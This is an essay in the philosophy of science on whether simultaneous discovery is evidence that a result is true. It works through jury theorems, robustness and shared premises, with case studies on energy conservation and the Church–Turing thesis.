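*Replication* is the deliberate repetition of a known study, copying the original procedure as closely as possible, to test its result. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, points out that a successful replication shows that the procedure gives the same result again, and that whether the result is true depends on how good the procedure is. A second discoverer does not know what answer to expect, so cannot steer towards it, and may also have used a different procedure. But someone who fails to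 replicate a known result has a finding to report, whereas someone who gets a different answer to an open problem may never publish it.

A result is *robust* if several different methods lead to it. Philosophers' favourite example comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin. To show that atoms and molecules exist, he compared thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. Perrin wrote in *Les Atomes* (1913) that the values agreed even though they came from widely different phenomena, and that this gave the existence of the molecule "a probability bordering on certainty".

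Robustness requires different methods but not different people, so Perrin could in principle have made every measurement himself. Two discoverers, however, may use the same method. Adams and Le Verrier, for example, both relied on observations of Uranus, and an error in these could have misled them both. Astronomers got a different kind of evidence when they saw Neptune through a telescope. Different methods seldom have the same flaw, so robustness protects against shared errors more directly than a second discoverer does.

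Philosophers disagree about why Perrin's thirteen methods are so persuasive. Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* compares several explanations. Nancy Cartwright took Perrin to be inferring the most probable cause of the agreement. Richard Dawid argues that, besides finding coincidence implausible, scientists must have no rival explanation that doesn't involve atoms and good reason to think they haven't overlooked one. Similarly, ruling out coincidence in a simultaneous discovery does not leave truth as the only explanation, because the discoverers may have had a common source.

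The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the term *consilience* for the agreement that occurs when a theory devised for one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class. Newton found that an attraction towards the Sun, weakening with the square of the distance, explained one of Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It also explained Kepler's other two laws, and universal gravitation explained the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell thought that no accident could produce such a coincidence.

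Castellani distinguishes consilience from robustness mainly by the element of surprise. Scientists often look for robustness on purpose, by varying their methods, but nobody expects consilience, and even two or three lines of evidence can be persuasive. Simultaneous discovery is also unplanned. But the discoverers may both be explaining the same few facts, and then the second explanation adds no new evidence.

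The best-known mathematical result about agreement is the *jury theorem*, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose that a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and that each member has the same chance of being right, greater than 50% and independent of whether the others are right. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and 98% in a group of 101.

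Simultaneous discoverers differ from a jury because nobody counts the people who disagreed with them or gave up, and because most problems have more than two possible answers. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin addressed the second difference by proving a version of the jury theorem for groups that choose among several answers and adopt the most popular. If each member is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, a large enough group will almost certainly get the right answer, even if its members are wrong more often than right.

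Both theorems assume that members' judgments are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people's judgments can be dependent even when they do not influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, so a convincing lie will mislead many of them. Scientists who have never met may likewise rely on the same published measurements.

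The appeal to common consent is the oldest of these arguments. Its classic version holds that God exists because nearly all peoples believe so. Loren Meierding traces it to the Stoics and Cicero, and uses Bayes' theorem to defend it as a reasonable inductive argument. According to *The Common Consent Argument*, people are now more likely to meet it as an example of the bandwagon fallacy. It counts everyone who holds a belief, including the majority who acquired theirs from parents, teachers or neighbours, whereas the collective-confirmation argument counts only people who worked out the result for themselves.

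### Descartes and Hudson against counting heads

René Descartes wrote in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* that there is no point in following the opinion with the most authorities behind it, because on a difficult question a few people are more likely to have found the truth than many. He made the same point in *Discourse on the Method* (1637), writing that "a plurality of suffrages is no guarantee of truth" when the truth is hard to find.

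He was right about majority votes. If each voter is more often wrong than right on a yes-or-no question, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse and a larger group does worse. But simultaneous discovery does not require a majority. Suppose a problem is so hard that each solver is right only 20% of the time, and the other 80% is spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers. Two solvers are both right 4% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer 0.64% of the time. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time, even if everybody else has a different answer. Agreement between a few people on a hard problem can therefore be good evidence, provided that wrong answers vary widely.

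Descartes also argued that unanimity would not be enough, because people who memorise other people's proofs do not become mathematicians unless they can solve problems themselves. This is a good point about understanding, but it does not show that agreement is poor evidence. Someone who knows only that two mathematicians have separately announced a theorem may have good reason to believe it without knowing why it is true.

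A modern version of the dispute is about what a layperson should do when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warned against simply siding with the larger number. His argument depended on the principle that opinions that are not independent add no weight to one another. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority is often a bad idea but denies that the principle holds in general. The principle fails when dependence is only partial. In the example with a 30% chance of a common source, the second solver still raises the probability from 60% to 77%. A follower who checks a source before relying on it also contributes that check, even without an original result.

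Hudson goes further than Descartes and concludes that there is no advantage in reaching the same result by several different procedures. One of his objections is that the argument makes confirmation too easy. He thinks an experiment and a trivial variation on it, such as the same experiment an hour later, count as conditionally independent. If so, a scientist could raise the probability of a result almost to its limit just by repeating the procedure, but real scientific support is much harder to obtain.

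However, repeated runs of an experiment are rarely conditionally independent. If a balance reads two grams too heavy, it will probably still do so an hour later. Given that the result is wrong, the first reading therefore makes the same wrong second reading more likely. Hudson attributes this to common causes unrelated to whether the result is true. His objection counts against anyone who assumes independence without checking, but it also explains why scientists value different instruments and methods.

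Hudson also has a counterexample to the idea that varied routes lead to truth. In it, three people in the sixteenth century believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. One trusts the Catholic Church, another has read Copernicus and found the arguments weak, and the third has read the ancient astronomer Ptolemy and been convinced. They have reached the same false conclusion in different ways. A defender of the idea could say that these were poor methods, but Hudson answers that each was quite sensible at the time.

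The example shows that agreement cannot guarantee truth, but the argument claims only that agreement makes truth more probable. There are also reasons to expect little from these three people's agreement. They were choosing between very few answers, and on a yes-or-no question, three independent solvers who are each right 60% of the time are still wrong 23% of the time when they agree. All three also lived under a sky that seems to turn around a motionless Earth. Hudson likewise attributes their agreement to a shared way of perceiving and thinking about the universe. He also chose the example because the belief is false, whereas the historians tend to choose cases because the result is true.

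Hudson's objection to an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon is more instructive. Salmon described witnesses who independently report the licence number of a cab near the scene of a crime. In Hudson's version there are ten witnesses, and the number consists of six random letters or digits. With 36 possible characters in each place, there are about 2.2 billion possible numbers, so even two people guessing at random would almost never match. Salmon thought agreement on such a detail would be persuasive even if none of the witnesses was particularly reliable.

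Hudson replies that the driver may have fitted a trick plate that hides the real number. All ten witnesses would then agree on the wrong number. Their agreement rules out coincidence and is excellent evidence of what the plate displayed, but it is no evidence that the plate was genuine, because a trick plate would have produced the same ten reports. The observers who mistook sunspots for planets likewise agreed on what they saw but misidentified it.

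Hudson would prefer scientists to use different procedures to learn different things about an object. If one test shows that something tastes sweet, another that it is white inside and another that it is crunchy, it is probably an apple. The findings fit together, and each adds new information. He notes that this approach would have counted against the sixteenth-century believers, because Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter did not fit well with their picture of the universe.

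This is good advice, but it does not eliminate arguments from agreement. Three different tests that all indicate an apple are still several procedures supporting one conclusion. It can also make sense to add a less reliable procedure to a reliable one when both test the same claim, contrary to what Hudson suggests. Suppose one solver is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and both spread their errors evenly over the same ten wrong answers. If the weaker solver independently agrees with the stronger one, the chance that their answer is right rises from 90% to 99%.

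### When everyone relies on the same premise

The collective-confirmation argument fails completely when the discoverers all reason correctly from the same premise and that premise might be false. Suppose a premise Q has a 70% chance of being true. It might be a published measurement, a law that everyone accepts, or an assumption so familiar that nobody states it. Anyone who reasons correctly from Q will arrive at result R. Two people do so separately and announce R.

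To see what this implies about Q, one needs the probability of the two announcements if Q is true and if Q is false. Both are 100%. The solvers take Q for granted and reason correctly, so they will announce R in either case. Bayes' rule gives

(1 × 0.7) ÷ (1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) = 70%.

A third solver multiplies the same terms by 1 again, as does every later solver, so Q never becomes more probable than it was before the first one started work. If R can be true only when Q is, then R also stays at 70%.

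The announcements do have some value, because people make mistakes in reasoning. If several people separately derive R from Q, that is good evidence that R follows from Q. This may be all that matters to a mathematician who is certain of the axioms, but a physicist who relies on a doubtful measurement has no more reason to trust it than before.

Jury theorems have a more general version of this limit. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann considered groups whose members all depend on the same facts and influences, which usually help them but sometimes mislead them. As the group grows, its chance of being right rises towards the chance that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way, rather than towards certainty. If the evidence points the right way in four cases out of five and the wrong way in the fifth, even a million careful people will be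 right only 80% of the time. New members can raise that limit only if they bring new observations rather than just interpret the old ones.

The biologist Richard Levins recognised the same problem in his own field. He recommended studying a complicated system with several simplified models that share one central assumption and differ in everything else. If all the models give the same result, it probably does not depend on the details in which they differ. It may still depend on the shared assumption, and Castellani quotes him as saying that the conclusion has strong support only "if we also have confidence that the constant part is true".

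People who reason from a premise Q may unintentionally test it, and their success then makes Q more probable. Suppose that anyone who reasons from Q when it is false has a 50% chance of running into a contradiction and giving up. Two people working independently are then four times as likely to both finish without trouble if Q is true as if it is false, which raises the probability of Q from 70% to 90%. To know whether this applies to a particular discovery, a historian has to find out whether the discoverers could have run into trouble if their premise had been false.

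Agreement is much stronger evidence when the solvers start from different premises. If two solvers rely on separate premises, each with a 70% chance of being true, and a false premise leads each solver to one of ten wrong answers at random, then an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they rely on the same premise, the figure is 70%.

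## Whether the discoverers found the same thing

The collective-confirmation argument assumes that several people reached the same result, which can be hard to establish. Two people may have claimed different things even though their theories share a name, or look alike to a later reader who knows which parts turned out to matter. Historians have argued about this most over the conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form while the total in an isolated system stays the same.

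### Kuhn's twelve pioneers

In "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery" (1959), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named twelve men who had reached at least part of the law of energy conservation, mostly between 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes Kuhn's account of how he chose them. Kuhn tried to include everyone whom contemporaries or immediate successors credited with independently reaching a significant part of the law. He then added Sadi Carnot and Gustave Hirn, because their work would have earned the same credit if people had known of it.

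Kuhn thought that only four of the twelve had both stated a general law and applied it with numbers. They were the German physician Robert Mayer, the Manchester physicist James Joule, the Danish engineer Ludvig Colding and the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who announced their ideas between 1842 and 1847. Carnot, Hirn, Marc Séguin and Karl Holtzmann had the narrower idea that heat and mechanical work can be exchanged at a fixed rate, and each calculated the rate or something equivalent to it. Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus Liebig had a broader but vaguer idea of a single "force" that appears as heat, electricity or motion and cannot be created or destroyed, but they did not quantify it.

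Kuhn was more cautious than his title suggests. He called the twelve "pioneers", not discoverers, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes his verdict that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". In Kuhn's view, the pieces of the theory appeared in a rapid and disorderly way and soon came together.

The pieces differed a good deal. In his only published book, from 1824, Carnot treated heat as a fluid called caloric. He thought a steam engine produces work because caloric passes from the hot furnace to the cold condenser without being used up, much as a mill produces work because water falls from one level to another. He therefore denied in print that heat turns into work. Kuhn counted him as a discoverer because he later changed his mind in private notes and calculated a conversion rate between heat and work, but the notes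 came out only in 1878, after his death in 1832.

Joule came to the subject from electric motors. He wanted to know how much zinc a motor's battery consumed for the work it did, as an engineer would ask how much coal a steam engine burned. In 1845 he described an experiment in which falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a closed container of water, and the turning wheel warmed the water. By his figures, warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as lifting 890 pounds by one foot.

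Grove demonstrated conversions without measuring a rate. He put a photographic plate in a box of water, wired it to some instruments and let light fall on it. According to Bowler and Morus (2020) in *The Conservation of Energy*, the light caused a chemical change on the plate, the change produced a current, and the current moved a magnetic needle and heated a metal coil, which expanded.

Colding started from the religious belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not perish. His teacher Hans Christian Ørsted, who had discovered that electric currents affect magnets, was cool towards the idea in 1840 and advised him to do experiments. By 1843 Colding had reported that the heat produced by friction was strictly proportional to the work done. But *Conservation and controversy* (Kragh, 2009) recounts that Colding also believed that thinking draws on the forces of nature.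 In 1856 he told the Royal Danish Academy that these forces must be in continuous decline as intellectual life grows, because the sum of the two is fixed. Physicists who accept the conservation of energy do not believe that thought uses up energy.

### Elkana's objection

Yehuda Elkana, another historian of science, replied to Kuhn in a 1970 paper. According to Katzir's summary in *Employment Before Formulation* (2019), Elkana argued that the discoverers had worked on different problems and reached different results. A group in England wanted to know how efficiently one kind of mechanical power could be converted into another, and this led them to show that heat is a kind of motion. Another group, mostly Germans, asked how animals produce heat and whether nature as a whole conserves anything. Helmholtz's work on these questions led to a mathematical law.

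Elkana's two results are separate claims. Heat could be a kind of motion even if some processes destroyed motion, and a quantity could be conserved in every process without anybody knowing what heat is. The vocabulary also makes it harder to tell whether the discoverers found the same thing. Most of them wrote of conserving "force", and "energy" came into use only late. If force means a push or a pull, as it does in physics now, it is false that nothing can create or destroy it. Readers have to translate the statement to make it true, and they do so already knowing the right answer.

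Later historians cast further doubt on whether the pioneers had found the same thing. Kenneth Caneva concluded that Colding had no concept of energy, and so no law about its conservation. Crosbie Smith argued that energy conservation was a cultural construction rather than a pre-existing truth about nature, and that William Thomson and his circle in northern Britain built it into a new way of doing physics. Kragh, who is more sympathetic to the idea of a multiple discovery, concedes that we recognise only with hindsight that even Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing.

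Elkana was right about the general law. Helmholtz derived it in 1847 from the assumption that all physical change can be reduced to particles attracting and repelling one another along the lines between them, and showed that it also followed from the impossibility of creating or destroying the power to do work. Nothing in Carnot or Grove resembles this derivation. Elkana's case is weaker when applied to the narrower claim that heat and work exchange at a fixed rate, since Mayer, Joule and Colding all stated it explicitly and gave a figure for the rate.

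### Labels, central messages and hindsight

Other critics thought the same problem affected multiples in general. The economist Jacob Schmookler, in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), objected that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's often put one general name on several different inventions. For example, James Rumsey's steamboat pushed itself along by squirting water out at the stern, while Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. They were the same invention only in the sense that each used a steam engine to drive a boat.

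The historian of technology Edward Constant examined this question in a 1978 article on the "diversity and co-evolution" of technological multiples, using the cases of steam turbines and Pelton wheels, which are water wheels whose cups catch a fast jet. In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval in Sweden blew steam through a nozzle onto a single wheel, which spun extremely fast and suited his cream separators. Charles Parsons in England passed the steam through many rows of blades, so that each row took a small share of the pressure, and used his turbine to generate electricity. A list of simultaneous inventions would count the steam turbine once, but an engineer would see two different solutions to the problem of using fast steam.

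The economist Don Patinkin looked for a stricter test while studying claims that others had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. He asked whether Keynes's idea was the *central message* of the earlier work or only a remark that a reader of Keynes could pick out afterwards. On this test he rejected two favoured candidates, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and the Swedish economists of the Stockholm School. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* credits Patinkin with a new approach to the sociology of economics but objects that he neglected the accepted sociological theory of knowledge.

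Most of Kuhn's twelve would fail Patinkin's test. Helmholtz would pass, and Mayer and Colding, who both set out to show that forces are indestructible, probably would too. Carnot would fail if judged by the book he published. Faraday would probably fail as well, since he used the idea that power cannot come from nothing as one argument in a dispute about how batteries work.

The test is a good way to decide who deserves credit, but it is too strict for weighing evidence. A measurement showing that the heat from friction is proportional to the work is still evidence, even if the person who made it mentions it only in passing. The test does help with remarks that their authors never worked out, because an author who makes many vague remarks will probably match some later theory by chance.

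Augustine Brannigan, a sociologist, went further in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981). He argued that discovery is a status other people grant to an event, often much later, rather than a property the event has when it happens. One of his examples was Mendel, whose paper on crossing plant varieties dealt with a familiar subject at the time. On this view, Mendel became the discoverer of the laws of heredity in 1900, when botanists arguing about priority found his old paper useful, so their rediscovery of his work partly created the discovery.

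Brannigan makes a strong point about the word "discoverer", but a historian can still say whether two people found the same thing. Mendel's paper records what he counted and what he concluded about his peas, and a historian can compare both with the results of 1900. Brannigan's argument does expose a risk in that comparison. If a historian uses the theory that won to choose which parts of two theories to compare, the parts that match will stand out and the rest will seem like the confusion of the period. The collective-confirmation argument then relies on agreement that the historian has supplied, and only for results that people already accept.

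### What partial agreement supports

Despite all these criticisms, simultaneous discovery can still support whatever the theories have in common. Kuhn discussed oxygen, which had at least three claimants, in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book on scientific revolutions. Joseph Priestley thought the gas was ordinary air stripped of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then supposed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier came to see it as a distinct component of the air. They disagreed about what the gas was, but both were right that a candle burned far better in it than in common air.

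The value of the reduced argument depends on how much the discoverers' findings have in common. The twelve discoverers Kuhn studied made three claims between them, and these differed greatly in strength.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Power cannot come from nothing | Most physicists by about 1800, and probably all twelve pioneers |
| Heat and work exchange at a fixed rate | Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz, Séguin, Holtzmann, Hirn, and Carnot in his notes |
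| One quantity stays the same through every kind of change | Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz with numbers; Mohr, Grove, Faraday and Liebig without |

The only claim common to all twelve, that perpetual motion is impossible, is the least informative. According to Bowler and Morus, most natural philosophers were already convinced of it by the end of the eighteenth century. Mayer learned it at the age of ten, according to Fowler's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*, when he built a model water wheel that was supposed to pump its own water back up and found that it would not. Because the twelve were repeating what their teachers believed, their agreement on this claim adds almost no evidence. The claim also implied little, since Carnot relied on it in his book while maintaining that heat is never converted into work.

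Even so, Katzir shows that from the late 1810s scientists such as Augustin Fresnel and André-Marie Ampère used loose ideas of this kind to reach new results in optics and electromagnetism, long before anyone stated the full law. Their success is better evidence for those ideas than the number of people who assumed them.

The fixed exchange rate between work and heat is more informative, because the discoverers' figures can be compared. In modern units, the accepted rate is about 4.19 joules of work per calorie of heat, the amount that warms a gram of water by one degree Celsius. Carnot's notes and Mayer's 1842 calculation both give about 3.6. Joule's paddle-wheel figure of 1845 comes to 4.8, and Colding got 3.7 in 1847.

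Mayer calculated his figure from the heating of air, Colding rubbed solids together and Joule stirred water. The highest figure is only a third above the lowest, and such different processes would be unlikely to agree this well if heat and work had no fixed relation. The agreement is good evidence for a fixed rate but poor evidence for any particular value, since the two figures closest to each other, Carnot's and Mayer's, are both about 14% too low. Mayer's was too low because he relied on other people's inaccurate measurements of how much heat air absorbs.

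The critics' worry about hindsight is weakest here, because people at the time saw the overlap too. Kipnis counted the names in 124 papers on these subjects from 1845 to 1872. Joule appears in 74, Mayer in 36, Helmholtz in 18 and Colding in four, while Mohr is not on the list. The most common concept by far was the mechanical equivalent of heat, which is the exchange rate between heat and work. The phrase "energy conservation" was rare. Physicists were comparing the men's figures for the rate well before anyone credited them all with the general law.

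The simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence for the general law. Only Mayer, Joule and Colding stated the law with numbers and, Kuhn believed, without knowing of one another. Their independence is now in doubt, because *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper of July 2026 that enlarges the twelve pioneers to twenty, concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their work, and that Mayer's papers were much better known than historians had thought. All three men also took some general principle of conservation more or less for granted on religious or metaphysical grounds, so their agreement partly reflects what they believed before their experiments. Physicists now have far better reasons to believe the law, above all that it has held in every process they have measured since.

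### Three definitions of calculation

Mathematicians can compare their results more exactly than physicists can, since a theorem is a definite statement. Whitty gives the example of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in formulas for adding powers of whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, and anyone can compare the two lists directly. When results overlap only in part, mathematicians can usually say which part. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about the greatest possible flow through a network in 1954, and Anton Kotzig in Bratislava proved a restricted version of it independently in 1956.

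The best-known modern case concerns a definition. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described what they called the main problem of mathematical logic, which was to find a method that would determine, for any formula of standard logic, whether it can be proved from the axioms. Logicians still call this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. The method had to be *effective*, meaning that a person with pencil and paper could carry it out in a finite number of steps by following exact instructions, without any insight.

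Someone who has such a method only needs to show it to people, who will see that it qualifies. Proving that no such method exists requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and that takes a precise definition of what a method can do. Three people each offered such a definition in 1936.

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, worked with his own system, the λ-calculus, in which a number is an operation. The number 3 is the operation of doing something three times, and adding 2 to it means doing the thing twice more. A function of whole numbers is *λ-definable* if an expression in this system produces its values by repeated substitution. Some simple functions were surprisingly hard to define, because an expression that can only do a thing *n* times has no obvious way of doing it *n* − 1 times. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, recounts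 that Church had almost convinced himself that subtracting one was impossible when his student Stephen Kleene found a way in 1932. After that, every calculable function they tried turned out to be λ-definable, and Church began to suspect that all calculable functions were.

Church also stated his proposal in terms of the *recursive* functions, which are defined by equations that fix a function's values step by step. For example, the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any later number is that number times the factorial of the one before. Kurt Gödel had given a general form of this idea in lectures at Princeton in 1934, and Church and Kleene proved that the recursive functions are the same as the λ-definable ones.

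Alan Turing, at Cambridge, described an imaginary machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, reads one square at a time, and can be in any of a finite number of internal states. Given the state and the symbol on the square, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing proposed that anything a person can calculate by rule can be calculated by some machine of this kind.

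Emil Post, in New York, described a worker instead of a machine. The worker moves along an endless row of boxes, following fixed directions. He can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether his box is marked. Post submitted his paper in October 1936, a few months after Turing, without knowing of Turing's paper. He had already gone well beyond what he published then. *Account of an Anticipation*, written around 1941 but published only in 1965, describes his work from the early 1920s, which included a counterpart to Turing's universal machine, the single machine that can imitate all the others.

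Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper, and in August 1936 he added an appendix showing that the two definitions cover the same functions. A machine can substitute one string of symbols for another, so a suitable table of instructions will work out any λ-expression. In the other direction, a λ-expression can imitate a machine's steps one by one. Post wrote that he expected his own definition to turn out equivalent as well, and it did.

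Church and Turing both concluded that the decision problem has no solution, Church a few months earlier. As far as the result goes, this is one of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery in the history of science. The functions Church could define are exactly those Turing's machines could compute, so when each man proved that the decision problem lay outside his own class, they proved the same theorem.

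But the equivalence covers only functions of whole numbers, and Turing meant his definition to cover other things too, such as real numbers. Jack Copeland also points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) that two statements can be about the same class of functions and still differ in meaning. Only Turing's statement was about machines, and that difference decided who believed each one.

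### The argument from confluence

The claim that these definitions capture everything calculable by rule is now called the *Church–Turing thesis*. The usual view is that it can't be proved like a theorem, because it connects an exact notion to an informal one. People therefore looked for evidence, and agreement among definitions was one of the first kinds they cited. Church wrote in 1936 that the equivalence of two such different and, in his view, equally natural definitions strengthened his reasons for thinking them general enough. In his 1952 textbook, Kleene added Turing's machines and several later definitions, including some of Post's. He wrote that the way so many different notions led to the same class was "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, called this the *argument by confluence*.

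Kleene chose the word "fundamental" well. A class of functions that keeps turning up is surely worth studying, but that doesn't make it the class of everything a person can calculate by rule.

A better reason to be impressed is that the agreement could have failed. In about 1934 Church told Gödel that if Gödel proposed any definition of calculability that seemed even partly satisfactory, Church would prove that λ-definability included it. Gödel then proposed his recursive functions, and Church and Kleene proved that they were all λ-definable. If one of them had not been, Church's thesis would have been false, since everyone agreed that recursive functions can be calculated. Turing's machines and Post's worker tested the thesis again in the same way.

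An earlier and simpler candidate for the class of all calculable functions, the *primitive recursive* functions that Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, had failed such a test. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rule but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

There is also a general trick for finding a computable function outside such a class. The primitive recursive functions can be put in a numbered list by rule. A new function can then be defined whose value at *n* is one more than the value at *n* of the *n*th function on the list. A person can calculate it, but it differs from every function on the list in at least one place. Kleene recalled that he tried to refute Church's thesis this way when Church proposed it, found that he could not, and became a supporter overnight. The trick fails there because some sets of instructions run for ever without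 giving an answer, and no rule can produce the list it needs, which would contain just the ones that always finish.

### Why Gödel was not persuaded

Gödel regarded Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935. Gödel later said that in 1934 he was also not at all convinced that his own definition covered every possible recursion. The proof that the two definitions were equivalent does not seem to have changed his mind. If he suspected that both were too narrow, their equivalence gave him no reason to think either was broad enough.

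Turing's paper convinced Gödel, who called its analysis correct "beyond any doubt". According to *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012), Gödel's friend Hao Wang recalled that Gödel treated the paper as the definitive work on the subject and mentioned neither Church nor Post in that context.

Turing asked what a person does when calculating, whereas Church had proposed a class of functions and checked that it had no obvious gaps. Turing listed what he took to be the essential features. The person writes symbols in squares on paper, using a finite number of different symbols. The person can take in only so many squares at a glance, and can shift attention only so far at a time. The next step depends on the symbols the person is looking at and the person's state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind matter. Every operation breaks down into steps that change at most one symbol.

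Turing then showed that one of his machines can do the work of anyone who is limited in this way. The machine's internal states stand in for the person's states of mind. For readers who distrusted talk of states of mind, he replaced those states with a written note that tells the person what to do next and how to write the next note. A critic of Turing can therefore say which item on the list is false, or what is missing from it.

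Church also had an argument, but he didn't justify its critical step. He treated a calculation as a proof in some system of logic, in which each step follows by a rule, and concluded that the function being calculated must be recursive. That follows if each rule is recursive. But Church had required only that the rules be calculable, and he simply interpreted this to mean recursive, which is close to what he had set out to show. The logician Wilfried Sieg calls this step the stumbling block in Church's analysis. Church conceded that Turing's version had the advantage of making the identification with ordinary calculability "evident immediately".

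Gödel did come to value the agreement. In 1946 he said that Turing's notion of computability was important largely because it does not depend on the formalism chosen, whereas provability depends on the system one is working in. But Turing's analysis, rather than the agreement, convinced him that the notion was the right one.

### Could they all share one error?

Georg Kreisel objected to the argument from confluence in 1965, asking of the equivalent definitions, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Because the definitions are equivalent, they are either all right or all wrong. Elliott Mendelson, who thought the argument merely inconclusive, agreed that the definitions might all describe something close to calculability but not identical to it. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich called the argument weak and pointed out that physicists had accepted Newton's mechanics for far longer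 than logicians have accepted Church's thesis.

A person can carry out the instructions of any Turing machine by hand, given enough time and paper, so none of the definitions includes anything that cannot be calculated. The only possible error is that they all leave out something that can be calculated. Gandy thought it possible that some genius would one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation".

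A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the agreement can go towards ruling this out. Suppose there is initially an even chance that the class is too narrow and that, if it is, each new definition has a 30% chance of exposing the gap by including a function the class lacks. If five definitions all give the same class, the probability that it is complete rises from 50% to 86% (1 ÷ (1 + 0.7⁵)). Now suppose that any gap has a 20% chance of being one that every logician of the time would miss. The same five agreements then raise the probability only to 75%, and no number of further definitions can raise it above 83% (1 ÷ 1.2).

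The definitions of 1936 were less varied than they look. Church, Gödel, Turing and Post were all describing a person who works step by step on finite strings of symbols, and three of them were thinking about the same problem of Hilbert's. If calculation could proceed in some different way, they would probably all have missed it. Later definitions that start from a different idea are therefore stronger evidence than further variations on the same one. In 1980 Gandy set out principles for mechanical devices instead of human calculators, including devices that change any number of symbols at once. He proved that no device that satisfies these principles can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

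Church thought that a calculable function that is not recursive would be a very large thing to have overlooked. When the Polish logician Józef Pepis claimed that such functions exist, Church replied in a letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*. He argued that if a function is calculable, there must be a valid proof of each of its values, but if it is not recursive, some of those values cannot be proved in any system of logic he had ever heard of. Discovering such a function would therefore mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic", so a sceptic has to believe that such a principle remains to be found. The argument doesn't show that there is no such function, and it assumes that a calculation always amounts to a proof.

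The equivalence of the definitions rules out a different worry, that the class of computable functions is a product of somebody's notation. Chen calls this independence from notation *coding invariance*. If the class had depended on Church's peculiar way of writing numbers, Turing's machines would not have produced the same class. The equivalence protects against a gap that all the definitions share only to the extent that the definitions differ. Turing's list gives better protection because people can examine its items one at a time, and they have. Gandy thought that Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape, and Gödel complained in 1972 that Turing ignored the fact that the mind is always developing. But Gödel's complaint is about what minds might eventually do, and he continued to accept Turing's account of what it is to follow a fixed rule.

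Post's worker bears on this more directly than the equivalence theorems do. According to *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020), Post's process is very similar to a Turing machine, although Post never speaks of a machine. Like Turing, he was trying to describe what a person does when calculating, and he wanted the description to be psychologically faithful as well as logically powerful. So two people who had not read each other reduced calculation to nearly the same few acts on a row of squares. They agreed on the analysis itself, on which the thesis rests, and this makes it less likely that either carelessly left out something a human calculator does. But both began by picturing a person alone with marks on paper, and their agreement cannot rule out an omission that comes from that picture.

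## Whether the discoverers were independent

Most simultaneous discoverers have at least as much in common as Turing and Post did, since people who shared nothing would be unlikely to work on the same problem. Galton inferred that such discoverers had drawn on a common source. If he was right, the collective-confirmation argument is weaker. The better a common source explains why two people agreed, the less reason we have to think they agreed because the result is true.

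A critic who doubts that the discoverers were independent has to name something they shared, and show both that the result depends on it and that it might be false. If two newspapers got the same football score from one news agency, their agreement shows only what the agency reported. Two accountants who get the same total for a column of figures also rely on something shared, the arithmetic they both learned, but nobody would distrust the total for that reason, because the arithmetic is sound.

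Simultaneous discoverers often share only a question. The shared question explains why they were working in the same years, but it usually doesn't determine their answer. A question can do so when it contains an assumption. Medieval observers who asked which planet they had seen crossing the Sun were bound to be wrong, however carefully they worked, because they hadn't seen a planet.

### What the timing shows

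If two people announce a result within days of each other, and news takes months to travel, the second can't have copied the first. Historians rely on short gaps for this reason. But when two people succeed at nearly the same time, the most likely explanation is often that the same event prompted both of them to start.

The computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's*, asked how two people can solve a problem almost at once after it has been open for decades. One of their examples is the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it in 1896.

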